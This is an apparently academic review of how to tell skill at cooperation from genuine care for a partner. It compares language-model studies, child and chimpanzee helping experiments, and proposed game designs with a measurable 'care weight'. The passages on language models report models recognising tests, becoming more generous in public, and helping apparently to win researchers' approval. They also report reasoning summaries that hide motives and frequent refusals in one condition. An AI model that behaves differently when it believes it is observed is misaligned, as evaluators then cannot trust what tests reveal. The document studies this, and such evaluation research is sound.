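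Better knowledge of the payoffs might not have changed this behaviour. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing an equal share and reaching the target paid more on average than keeping everything and missing it. Three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they still contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk level.

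Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a single game, so their results don't show that Claude Fable 5.1 was generous out of habit. But in Perrault and Wilder's experiment, the partner always gained something when the chooser gave up credits. A model with a fixed habit of choosing the less selfish package would look the same as a model that cared. Adding a package that took credits from the chooser without benefiting anyone would help tell them apart.

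### Role-play, wording and awareness of a test

These experiments also depend on models treating imaginary stakes as if they mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol lost no real credits, and it was not actually shut down when it chose the package that included its shutdown. Perrault and Wilder accept that they relied on the models' willingness to play a role, or perhaps on a learned tendency to seek high scores in anything that resembles a test. They present their findings mainly as an illustration of the method and doubt that the results predict how the models behave elsewhere.

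Small changes in presentation can matter too. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in familiar economic games. Listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But changes to presentation alone shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as a different personality or a moral description of the actions, shifted it in 56 of 111. Perrault and Wilder varied which package came first, which guards against a preference for the first option but not against the influence of words such as "continuation".

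A model may also have read about the game. In the Ultimatum Game, a player who refuses an offer normally gets nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing earned 40 points, which made it better to refuse any lower offer. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer to match the new payoffs. A model that makes a fair or generous offer in a well-known game may likewise be repeating what people did in published experiments.

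Finally, a model may realise that it is in a test. Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each model for any mention of this in its reasoning or stated reasons. GLM 5.3 mentioned it in 19 percent of private choices, 27 percent of public ones and 46 percent of those where it was told outright that this was an evaluation. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 4, 5 and 29 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of its 400 responses. The models often didn't mention a test even when they had just been told about it, so the lack of a mention is not evidence that a model was unaware. The models' figures are also hard to compare, because only GLM 5.3's full reasoning was available.

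A model's reasoning does not reliably reveal its motive either. When GLM 5.3 became more generous in public, its reasoning usually referred to reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol's change in behaviour suggested a motive, but the summaries of its reasoning often showed little or no sign of it.

The private version of the experiment hides the choice from the partner but not from the researchers. A model that predicts they will approve of generosity has a reason to be generous even if no other model will find out. Such help would be instrumental, aimed at winning the researchers' approval. Perrault and Wilder warn against dismissing this behaviour as unreal, since language models constantly infer what people expect of them and may do the same when their actions have real consequences. A partner would benefit from the help whatever the reason for it, but could not rely on getting it from a model that inferred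 nobody was watching.

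## How studies of children and chimpanzees separate collaboration from helping

Psychologists who study toddlers and apes also have to infer motives from behaviour. If two chimpanzees pull on ropes to drag a box of food within reach, each may want only its own share.

In 1937, Crawford gave chimpanzees a box too heavy for one animal to move. Hirata and Fuwa (2006) report in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals in a cooperative task* that the chimpanzees did not cooperate until Crawford taught each of them to pull when given a verbal cue. Later they cooperated without the cue and began to solicit a partner when they needed one, by touching it, putting an arm over its body or calling. But a chimpanzee that wanted only food would have had the same reason to solicit a partner.

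Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) describe Wolfgang Köhler's observation of three chimpanzees who moved a heavy cage under some food. One climbed up and took the food, and the other two got nothing. Köhler thought that all three had the same aim and understood one another's intentions, but each could have taken part without wanting the others to eat. Chimpanzees may not even value the company, since Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*, found that they preferred to work alone when working together brought no greater reward.

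### When a partner stops playing

One way to test whether players are interested in more than the reward is to interrupt a joint activity and see what they do. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, had children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees play four games with a human adult. In one game, a player pushes up a cylinder so that the other can take a toy out of it. In another, a player sends a block down a tube and the other catches it in a tin can. At a set point the adult stopped playing. The pause lasted 15 seconds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*. Every child tried at least once to get him to continue, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees were also uninterested in the purely social games.

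Three chimpanzees are far too few to represent a species, and the choice of games seems to have affected the results. In *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos*, MacLean and Hare (2013) found that bonobos and chimpanzees would pass a ball back and forth with a person and try to restart the game when it stopped. They preferred to play with the object alone when the partner was another ape.

The children's behaviour is ambiguous too. A child who hands the adult his tin can may only want the next block to come down the tube. On this "social tool" explanation, the child treats the adult as a piece of equipment. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) tested it in *Collaborative partner or social tool?* by changing two things about the original experiment.

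The experiment varied whether the child needed the adult and why the adult stopped playing. The cylinder and tube games required two players. In two other games, each player could act alone, by pressing a lever to make a toy rabbit appear or by letting a toy train roll down a ramp. Sometimes the adult was unable to go on, for instance because she had accidentally knocked her train to the floor. At other times she was unwilling, and put the train on the floor on purpose. A child who sees the adult as a tool should encourage her mainly in the games that need two players.

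The table shows the share of interruptions in which the children encouraged the adult by pointing, offering her an object or speaking to her. Each age group had 24 children.

| Age | Adult unable | Adult unwilling | Two players needed | One player enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 39% | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| 21 months | 33% | 19% | 27% | 27% |

The children encouraged the adult about equally often whether or not they needed her, and more often when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling. Both results count against the social tool explanation, although the evidence is modest. The latter difference was borderline statistically significant in the older group, and was significant in the younger group only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A sample of 24 could also miss a small effect of needing the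 adult.

The experiment shows more about what the children understood than about whether they cared. They seem to have treated the adult as someone with intentions, and to have wanted her to play. But they may have encouraged her for their own enjoyment, because a child who likes playing with someone needs that person's company even if the rabbit would appear without it. Neither version required the children to give anything up.

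### When one partner has already been paid

*Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) tested whether children would keep working with a partner when they had nothing left to gain. In the study, 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked in pairs on an apparatus that held a reward for each of them. One child got access to her reward early, and her partner could get his only if she kept working.

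The two children have a common interest until one of them gets her reward early. If further work takes 1 point of effort from her and brings her partner a reward worth 4 points, she will carry on only if her care weight, w, is above 0.25. Before the early reward, she would have worked for her own reward even with a w of zero.

The three-and-a-half-year-olds eagerly helped their unlucky partners, but the younger children did not, even though a second experiment confirmed that they understood how the task worked. Warneken and colleagues (2012) note that children can already coordinate skilfully with other children in new situations by their second birthday. So in children, the ability to work together seems to develop long before the readiness to finish a task for a partner's sake. The comparison is rough, because the evidence for early skill comes from different tasks.

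Hamann and colleagues added a control in which one child needed help but the two had not been collaborating. The older children helped less readily in this control, so concern for any child without a reward cannot fully explain why they helped their partners. Working together may have made the child who had her reward fonder of her partner, or made her feel that she owed him the rest of the work. Hamann and colleagues favour the second explanation, and take the result as a sign that children begin to grasp the obligations of joint activity during their third year. If so, the child is keeping to an agreement, which she could do without caring much how her partner fares.

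Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave chimpanzees a similar pulling task with three conditions:

- One chimpanzee had already received food for free, and its partner needed help to get some.
- The two had begun to collaborate, and then one needed the other's help.
- A chimpanzee could perform the helping action, but its partner did not need it.

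The chimpanzees helped significantly more often in both of the first two conditions than in the third. They helped even though the partner did not beg, but experience should have made it clear that the partner wanted the food. Unlike the older children, the chimpanzees helped no more during collaboration than without it.

The chimpanzees often helped a partner when they had no more food to gain, and having worked together made no measurable difference to their helping. An observer who had watched two chimpanzees pull together would therefore have learned nothing about whether one would help the other. The 2012 paper by Warneken and colleagues summarises the chimpanzees' behaviour by saying that they did not remain committed after receiving their reward. That is fair as a comparison with children, but it can leave the impression that the chimpanzees walked off.

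### Feeding another at no cost

A prosocial-choice test removes the joint task. In *Chimpanzees Are Indifferent to the Welfare of Unrelated Group Members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let 18 captive chimpanzees choose between getting food only for themselves and getting the same food while also delivering an equal portion to the enclosure opposite, where another chimpanzee from the group was sometimes waiting. A chooser with any positive w should prefer to feed both, since its own portion is the same either way.

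The chimpanzees chose the option that put food in both enclosures no more often when the other enclosure was occupied than when it was empty. The empty enclosure is an important control. A chimpanzee might reach for that option simply because it sees more food, and without the control this would look like generosity.

The result fits a w of zero, but it also fits an animal too absorbed in its own food to notice what happened opposite. Later experiments give some support to this second explanation. Melis, Warneken and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items*, acknowledge that chimpanzees failed to provide food in several experiments where they could have done so at no loss to themselves. In their own experiments, the helper could not get the food for itself, and chimpanzees did help others obtain it. The most important factor seemed to be whether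 the recipient tried to reach the food or get the helper's attention. Horner and colleagues (2011) let seven female chimpanzees choose between coloured tokens to exchange for food, and the chimpanzees preferred the token that also fed a partner.

Other evidence comes from tasks without food for the helper. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees handed an out-of-reach object to an unfamiliar person about as reliably as 18-month-old children, whether or not they were rewarded. In another experiment, chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee into a room with food. Warneken (2009) concludes that altruism is not a single trait, and that an animal may be more altruistic in fetching things for others than in sharing food with them. If so, a single care weight is too simple to describe even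 a chimpanzee, and a tester who measured it only with food would get the wrong value for other kinds of helping.

Some of this apparent help may be a by-product of training. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) suspected that chimpanzees perform whatever action an experimenter has taught them, whether or not it benefits another animal. In their experiments, releasing a box gave the recipient food for one group of chimpanzees and kept food from the recipient for another. The chimpanzees released it regardless of the effect on their partners. Huynh and colleagues made a similar check with language models, and several models kept contributing to a pool when their contributions helped nobody.

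*Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct* (Melis, Engelmann and Warneken, 2018) rejects that conclusion. The control used by Greenberg and colleagues supports this view, because chimpanzees that were only repeating a learned action should have performed it as often when their partner didn't need it. Most likely, chimpanzees sometimes act for another's benefit, but some tests count habit as help and others make the partner's need too hard to see.

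### Leaving instead of helping

People who help without a material reward may still have a selfish motive. Someone who is upset by another's suffering may help in order to relieve their own distress. The psychologist Daniel Batson proposed testing this by letting people leave, which would also end their distress.

Suppose that watching someone suffer is as bad for an observer as losing 8 points, and taking the sufferer's place is as bad as losing 6. An observer with no concern for the sufferer will trade places if she would otherwise have to keep watching, but she will leave if she can do so at no loss. An observer who wants the suffering to end for the other person's sake has a reason to help even if she can leave, because the suffering would continue without her there.

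In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman named Elaine appear to receive electric shocks. The students believed the broadcast was live, but it was a recording of an actress. After two of ten planned rounds, each student could offer to take Elaine's place. Some had been told they would watch only those two rounds, and others that they would watch all ten. The researchers also told half the students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, expecting this to make them feel more for her. The table shows how many offered to take the remaining shocks.

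| Elaine described as | Free to stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Like the student | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to watch, and mostly left when they could. Students who thought she was like them mostly helped either way. Among students who could leave, two out of 11 in the first group helped, compared with ten out of 11 in the second. These groups were small, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The second group does not seem to have been helping just to avoid an unpleasant sight.

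Critics pointed out that a student who left the room might still think about Elaine. If she identified with Elaine, she might expect to feel guilty all evening or to think less of herself. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to feel better. In one of their experiments, participants helped less if they believed a drug would keep their mood from changing for a while. Batson and colleagues replied with an experiment in which participants who felt empathy helped even when they expected something else to cheer them up. In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection: people who feel empathy for someone come to see part of themselves in that person, so they are partly helping themselves. The word "continuation" raised a similar problem in Perrault and Wilder's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

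Each of these explanations needs its own experiment, and critics can usually propose another explanation. Batson's results are good evidence against the simplest one, that people help only to relieve their own distress and would leave instead if escape were easy. Together with the later experiments, they make pure egoism look increasingly contrived, though they don't rule it out. The ease-of-escape design is still useful because it changes what a selfish helper should do without changing the victim's need, which a shared score can never do.

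### When coordinating makes people kinder

The evidence so far suggests that coordination and care are separate, and that an experimenter can find one without the other. The strongest evidence against a complete separation is that coordinating with a partner can make people more willing to help that partner.

*Prosocial effects of coordination* (Michael, McEllin and Felber, 2020) reviews this research. In one experiment it describes, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, if they played rounds of the Stag Hunt with the same partner in between. In another, people gave away more money in a Dictator Game after playing a coordination game. Infants who had been bounced in time with an adult were more likely to help that adult afterwards. Similarly, in a 2011 study by Hamann and others, three-year-olds who found three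 rewards when their partner found only one almost never shared, but they usually evened out the rewards if the two had pulled them in together.

Michael and colleagues list three motives that coordination might strengthen: concern for the partner's well-being; trust, which makes it less risky to cooperate; and a sense of commitment, the feeling that one should not let down a partner who is relying on one. Their definition of prosocial behaviour does not separate these motives. It counts an act as prosocial if the agent would be less likely to perform it when it did not benefit the other. They say this excludes benefits that are only a means to a further end, but it doesn't, since someone who does a favour purely to get one back would also stop if the favour were useless to the recipient.

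They do suggest ways to tell commitment from concern. Someone who buys cigarettes for a friend who wants them may be acting from commitment, but perhaps not from concern for the friend's well-being. If someone carries on with a partner's project after the partner has dropped it, they seem committed to the project, because finishing it no longer helps the partner.

Chennells, Woźniak and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated decision-making boosts altruistic motivation*, tried to separate trust from the willingness to sacrifice. In their first experiment, 52 people played a choosing game on a computer, 90 rounds with the same partner and 90 with a new partner each round. The partners were programs, but the players believed they were people. In each round, the partner supposedly picked a number of points. The player could pick the same number, which gave both that amount, or an alternative, which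 gave points only to the player. The alternative ranged from 100 points less than the partner's choice to 250 points more.

If matching gives each player 400 points and the alternative gives the player 500, a player who matches gives up 100 points so that the partner gets 400. A player who acts on payoffs alone will match only if w is above 0.25. Across the tempting rounds, the required w ranged from about 0.11 to 1, so these rounds test willingness to sacrifice. The partner's decision could not hurt the player, so the choice did not depend on trust.

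Players matched more often with a fixed partner than with changing partners (odds ratio 1.53, 95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 2.37). A player who matched half the time with changing partners would match about 60 percent of the time with a fixed one. In an exploratory analysis, the difference appeared only in rounds where the alternative was tempting, as one would expect if the difference reflects a willingness to give something up.

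The second experiment, with 97 new participants, reversed the roles. Now the partner could be tempted, and the player chose whether to rely on the partner or take a smaller, safe amount. Players trusted a fixed partner less than changing ones (the odds of trusting were 0.71 times as high), so greater trust does not explain the first result.

Chennells and colleagues use "altruistic motivation" for any motive to give something up for someone else's benefit. They accept that their players may have cared about the partner's outcome, felt indebted or committed, or half expected to meet the partner again. They do not discuss a gap in their design. Players coordinated in both conditions, which differed in whether the partner stayed the same, and seeing one player number 90 times may make people kinder to that player even without coordination. A comparison with 90 equally long rounds of unconnected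 play would have shown how much coordination adds. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because the lower end of the interval is barely above 1.

Findings from other studies are also mixed. A study of joint drumming by Brazilian and German preschoolers found no prosocial effects. Some experiments found that people became kinder only to the person they had coordinated with, but at least one found that they also became kinder to people who had taken part in a different task. Michael and colleagues report one drumming experiment in which people helped less after failed coordination than after successful coordination, but they think a sincere attempt may often be enough to make people more helpful, since it shows that the partner is willing to adapt. If so, a pair that tried hard but scored badly would feel as kindly toward each other as a pair that scored well.

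### From people to trained agents

This research gives a reason to doubt, at least for people, the strong form of the claim that success with a partner is no evidence of care. Two people who have worked well together are probably somewhat more willing to make sacrifices for each other than they were before.

The explanations proposed for this effect are specific to creatures with a certain history. According to the interdependence hypothesis, early humans evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another. Working with someone was a sign of having a stake in their welfare, so looking after them was in one's own interest. Other explanations appeal to reputation, returned favours or a feeling of belonging to the same group. All of these explanations assume individuals with partly separate interests, who could gain or lose by how they later treated a partner.

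An agent trained on shared soup points has no such history, and its training gives it no reason to become kinder to a cook it has worked with. It could respond to earlier events in the game, but only in ways that earned points in training.

Chimpanzees can coordinate and sometimes help, but working together did not make them help more in an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. Hamann and colleagues likewise found in 2011 that collaboration led children, but not chimpanzees, to share more equally. If the link between collaborating and helping or sharing can be missing in one of our closest living relatives, its presence in people is weak evidence that a kitchen agent has it.

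Language models are a less clear case because they learn from text in which people grow attached to their teammates and stay loyal to them. A model might reproduce that pattern, perhaps without the mechanism that produces it in people. Even then, its success with one partner would be much stronger evidence of how it treats that partner afterwards than of how it would treat the next stranger.

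## Modified tests that could separate skill from care

Psychologists learned about chimpanzees' motives by keeping the apparatus the same and changing who could get the food. Researchers could do this in a simulated kitchen by changing only who gets the points. Some suitable games already exist, but the kitchens with switched payoffs, the version of Hanabi with separate scores and the procedure for checking these tests are proposals. The point values in this section are invented.

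### Three matched kitchens

In the kitchen that Carroll and colleagues built, every soup gives each player 20 points. The proposed test uses three copies of one of their layouts, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. The layout, the partner and the required actions stay the same, and only the payoff changes:

- In the shared kitchen, each soup gives 20 points to both cooks.
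- In the partner's kitchen, it gives 20 points to the partner and none to the agent.
- In the unpaid kitchen, it gives nobody any points.

The partner is a program with a fixed routine, so it works equally hard in all three. The agent loses 5 points for each soup it helps to make. Without this penalty, a selfish agent in the partner's kitchen would have no reason to choose either way, and might help by chance. The tester deducts the points directly instead of making the agent walk further, which would also make the task harder.

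In the shared kitchen, helping changes the agent's utility by 15 + 20w, where w is its care weight, so it helps if w is above −0.75. In the partner's kitchen the change is −5 + 20w, so it helps only if w is above 0.25. In the unpaid kitchen the change is −5 for every w, so it doesn't help. Each kind of agent therefore shows a different pattern of helping across the three kitchens.

| Agent | Shared kitchen | Partner's kitchen | Unpaid kitchen |
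|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, w = 0 | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Skilled, w = 0.5 | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| Skilled, acts from habit | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Unskilled | Makes no soup | Makes no soup | Makes no soup |

The unpaid kitchen controls for habit, as the empty enclosure did in the chimpanzee experiments. An agent that still gives up 5 points there must have a reason other than its partner's points. It may be repeating what it learned, or it may value soup for its own sake. If an agent helps 90 percent of the time in the partner's kitchen and 60 percent of the time in the unpaid one, only the difference of 30 percentage points depends on whether the partner gains.

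Tests of this kind already exist for animals and people. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the usual method. An experimenter trains an action with a reward, makes the reward less valuable, and then sees whether the action continues. The experimenter withholds the reward during the test so that the subject can't learn anything new from it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink, and before each test they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, so their pressing was not just a habit.

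*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes a version in which people learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters disconnected one electrode, told the participants, and tested whether they still responded to the signal for that shock. The paper reports five failed attempts to induce habits. Long practice does not always produce a habit, so a tester should check for one in each agent.

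### Estimating the care weight from a range of costs

The partner's kitchen shows only whether w is above or below 0.25. To estimate w more closely, the tester can vary how many points the agent gives up to help, while keeping the partner's gain at 20 points. If the agent gives up c points by helping, it helps when w is above c ÷ 20.

| Cost to the agent | Helps if w is above | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 | w = 1.2 |
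|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 5 | 0.25 | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 10 | 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| 20 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

An agent that helps at a cost of 5 but refuses at 10 has a w between 0.25 and 0.5. Testing more costs between 5 and 10 would narrow the range. Real agents are less consistent, so the tester looks for the cost at which the agent helps half the time. If it helps 70 percent of the time at a cost of 5 and 30 percent at a cost of 10, a straight line between those two points crosses 50 percent at a cost of 7.5. The estimate of w is then 7.5 ÷ 20, or 0.375.

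Perrault and Wilder have already used this method with language models. They looked for the exchange rate at which a model was equally likely to favour itself or its partner. They first offered rates of 0.25, 1 and 4, then ran four more rounds with rates close to the point where the model's choice changed. The method works only when the model makes a choice, and in one condition Claude Fable 5.1 refused 43 of 48 requests, so the estimate there came from five answers.

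A tester should also vary the partner's gain. If the partner gains only 10 points, an agent with a w of 0.3 should stop helping when it would lose more than 3 points, compared with 6 before. An agent that still gives up as many as 6 points may be following a rule about how much it can lose. Its switching point would then not measure how much its partner's points matter to it.

To detect spite, the tester can reward the agent for helping. If helping brings the agent 2 points and its partner 20, the agent refuses only if w, the weight it gives its partner's points, is below −0.1.

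### Games that already have some of these payoffs

A game called Externality Mushrooms, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), comes close to the matched kitchens. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2 points, divided equally among all players, and a blue one gives 3 points, divided among everyone except the eater. With five players, an agent that gives each other player's points a weight of w values the mushrooms as follows:

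- Red: 1
- Green: 0.4 + 1.6w
- Blue: 3w

On these payoffs alone, the agent should eat red mushrooms if w is below one third and blue ones if w is above one third, and green is never the best choice.

The eater also cannot move while digesting. A blue mushroom takes 10 steps longer to digest than a red one, both in the original game and in *SocialJax* (2025), a later test suite. If the agent could have eaten another red mushroom in that time, choosing blue means giving up 2 points, so w has to be above two thirds.

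Eating a blue mushroom can make mushrooms of all three colours grow back, but eating a red one brings back only red. A selfish player might therefore eat blue to have more mushrooms to eat later. A tester who wanted to estimate w would have to make regrowth independent of what the players eat.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a small kitchen in which a cook loses 0.2 points for each step it takes, and both cooks gain 10 points for each onion delivered. Suppose either cook could deliver the last onion, but the agent would need four steps and its partner eight. If the agent goes, it loses 0.8 points and saves its partner 1.6, so it should go if w, the weight it gives its partner's points, is above 0.5. This would be clearer evidence of care if the game ended with that delivery. Otherwise a selfish agent might go because a faster delivery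 leaves both cooks more time to earn points.

### Changing the circumstances of the help

Further versions of the partner's kitchen could test particular explanations for helping. All are proposals, though most have a counterpart in existing research. The table compares two versions of each and gives the value of w above which the agent helps.

| What changes | One version | w needed | Other version | w needed |
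|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of rewards | Partner's soup first | −0.5 | Agent's soup first | 0.25 |
| Partner's need | Earns 12 points alone | 0.63 | Earns nothing alone | 0.25 |
| Who learns of the help | The next partner | 0.05 | No other player | 0.25 |
| Partner's private wish | Costs the team nothing | 0 | Costs each player 4 points | 0.67 |

**Order of rewards.** The cooks make two soups, one that earns the agent 20 points and one that earns its partner 20. The agent loses 5 points for each soup it helps make. If they have to finish the partner's soup before starting the agent's, a selfish agent helps with both and ends up with 10 points. If the agent's soup comes first, as in the early-reward studies of children and chimpanzees, a selfish agent stops after it. The agent has to know that the game ends after the second soup, because otherwise a selfish agent may help with that soup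 in the hope of getting more help later.

**Partner's need.** An agent that cares about its partner should be more willing to give up points when the partner needs the help. If the partner would earn 12 points alone, helping adds only 8, so the agent should help only if w is above 5 ÷ 8. Biswas and colleagues distinguish kitchens that require cooperation from kitchens where it is optional, but their two layouts also differ in other ways. The proposed test uses one layout and gives the partner its own onions in one version. It should also give the agent the number of points the partner can earn alone, because an agent that misjudges its partner's ability could look indifferent.

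**Who learns of the help.** Suppose the agent's next partner will see what it did, and half the time will return the favour with help worth 8 points. The expected return is 4 points, which reduces the agent's average loss from helping from 5 points to 1. Perrault and Wilder have compared public and private choices in language models. The comparison is less useful for an agent trained only in single games, because it has never had a reputation to protect and may behave the same way in public and in private whether or not it cares.

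A test could give the partner a private wish. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where a person prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained with fictitious co-play ignored this preference, and the pair made worthless soups of mixed onions and tomatoes. But an agent that followed the preference might have done so only to avoid wasting ingredients.

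In the proposed version, the partner goes along with whichever ingredient the agent uses first and privately gains 10 points from tomato soup. If both soups also pay each player 20, any agent with a positive w should choose tomatoes. If tomato soup instead pays each player only 16, choosing it loses the agent 4 points and gains the partner 6, so the agent should choose tomatoes only if w is above two thirds.

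Another test could make a high team score harm a third party. Suppose each soup gives each of the two cooks 20 points but uses onions from a neighbouring kitchen, so a third cook loses 60. If the agent gives the third cook's points a weight of v, making the soup is worth 20 + 20w − 60v to it. An agent that gives its partner no weight stops making soup if v is above one third. An agent with a w of 1 stops only if v is above two thirds, because it also counts what its partner would lose by stopping. Caring more about a teammate can therefore make an agent more willing to harm an outsider, so a tester needs to measure the two weights separately.

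### Hanabi with separate scores

In Hanabi, a player who gives no useful hint may be unwilling to help or may not know which hint the partner will understand. The proposed version gives every player the same codebook, a fixed list of what each hint means. The meanings can be arbitrary, and could even include a convention that Carroll and colleagues mention, in which trained agents hinted "red" or "yellow" to show that the newest card was playable. Every condition uses the same codebook, so nobody has to find a convention, and only the payoffs differ.

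Each player then scores only for the cards they play themselves. Suppose Ann and Ben each have one turn left. Ann can play a card worth 1 point to her, or give a hint that lets Ben play a 5, which the tester has made worth 4 points. Ben follows the codebook and will not play the 5 without the hint. If Ann hints, she gives up 1 point and Ben gains 4, so she should hint if w is above 0.25. If Ben's card is worth 2 points, w has to be above 0.5, and if it is worth 1 point, w has to be above 1.

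The tester can also repeat the matched conditions. If both players receive every point, a hint brings Ann 4 points and playing her own card brings her 1, so a selfish Ann should hint. If Ben's card scores no points for either player, she should play her own. If Ann gives the wrong hint when the points are shared, she has not learned the codebook well enough for the test.

Using only the final turns removes two selfish reasons to help. Earlier in the game, Ann might give Ben a hint so that he would give one back, or because playing his card would let her play the next one in that colour.

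### Teammates with private goals

Tests of ad hoc teamwork usually record only the team's score. A modified test could record each player's payoff separately and vary what the teammates want.

Some existing games already give players separate rewards, but not always in a way that reveals w. In the version of level-based foraging in *TransAM* (2025), two agents look for four pieces of food, and each agent's reward depends on its share of what they capture. If one captures the food of level 1 and the other captures levels 2, 3 and 4, they receive 0.1 and 0.9. If the total counts only captured food, the two shares always add up to 1. An agent with a share of r then has a utility of

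r + w(1 − r) = w + (1 − w)r

This rises with r for every w below 1, so a selfish agent and a fairly caring one both want as much of the food as possible. Differences in w are therefore almost as hard to detect in this game as in a common-payoff game. A tester could avoid this problem by awarding a fixed number of points for each piece of food.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a game in which sixteen players with different tastes share a field of berries in three colours. Each player gets 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other, and can replant unripe berries in another colour. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so an agent that plants someone else's favourite may be joining the majority to get ripe berries sooner rather than being generous.

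The proposed version fixes the ripening rate and assigns each plant to one player, so that only that player can eat from it. Replanting a teammate's berry in that teammate's favourite colour then gives the teammate 1 extra point. If the agent loses half a point because of the time this takes, it should replant only if w is above 0.5.

The tester should run each game once with the teammates' goals stated and once without. An agent that helps only when the goals are stated is probably willing to help but bad at working out what others want. If an agent refuses in both versions and can clearly do the replanting, its refusal is better evidence of a low w.

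### Checking the tests on agents with known weights

Before using any of these tests on an unfamiliar agent, researchers should find out whether it works on agents whose care weights they know. The proposed check has four steps:

1. Train agents on their own points plus w times their partner's, with w set at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
2. Save copies of each agent early, midway and at the end of training, and measure each copy's skill in the shared kitchen.
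3. Have a second team, which doesn't know the weights, estimate w for every copy.
4. Compare the estimates with the true weights and with the measured skill.

The researchers can then fit the equation

estimated w = a + b × true w + d × skill

For a sound measure, a and d are close to 0 and b is close to 1. The invented results below show why the choice of measure matters.

| True w | Skill | Soups in shared kitchen | Soups made for partner at a cost of 5 | w from switching point |
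|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | High | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Low | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | High | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |

The number of soups made in the shared kitchen measures skill and does not depend on the weight w. The number made for the partner depends on both skill and w, so it fails the check. Only the switching point recovers the true value of w at both levels of skill.

A switching point can still be biased if the tester counts only successful help. Suppose an agent tries to help 80 percent of the time when helping means giving up 5 points, but completes only 60 percent of its attempts. The tester sees it help 48 percent of the time and concludes that w is slightly below 0.25, although the agent was usually willing to give up the points. The tester can correct for this using the shared kitchen. If the agent also completes 60 percent of soups there, dividing 48 by 60 recovers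 the 80 percent. This assumes that the agent always tries in the shared kitchen, which should hold for any agent that wants the points.

Parts of this check already exist. McKee and colleagues trained agents with known social value orientations, though they set each orientation as a target angle, which is not the same as a care weight. The later Coins experiment varied the agents' competence as well as their orientation.

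A method from Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, would fit the formula for w more closely. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. Relative to its own reward, it therefore gives each other player's reward a weight of

w = (1 − s) ÷ ((n − 1)s)

With two players, keeping 80 percent gives a w of 0.25. But training with shared rewards can also affect skill. McKee et al. and Willis et al. both discuss "lazy" agents, which neglect the task because their teammates' work also earns them reward. Researchers therefore have to measure each agent's skill rather than assume that equal training produced equal skill.

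The check should also include agents that seem to care but help for other reasons. One would help in every kitchen out of habit. Another would return favours, like the agents in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). Baker's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. In a single round, a player should cooperate only if w, the weight it puts on the other player's points, is above 0.5.

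During training, Baker varied how much of their rewards the agents shared from game to game and gave them imprecise information about the amount. In the test, the agents shared no rewards and knew this. They still cooperated with copies of themselves, but defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. A tester who looked only at games between copies would estimate a w above 0.5, but a sound test should put w near zero because the agents' rewards in the test gave their partners no weight.

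### Agents that can't see the payoffs

The three matched kitchens work only if the agent knows which payoffs apply. An ordinary Overcooked agent sees the cooks, onions and pots but may have no information about the scoring rule. If a tester moves it from the shared kitchen to the partner's kitchen without further training, it sees the same room and will go on making soup. It would do the same in the unpaid kitchen, which would correctly show that its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, but not what it would do if it knew about them.

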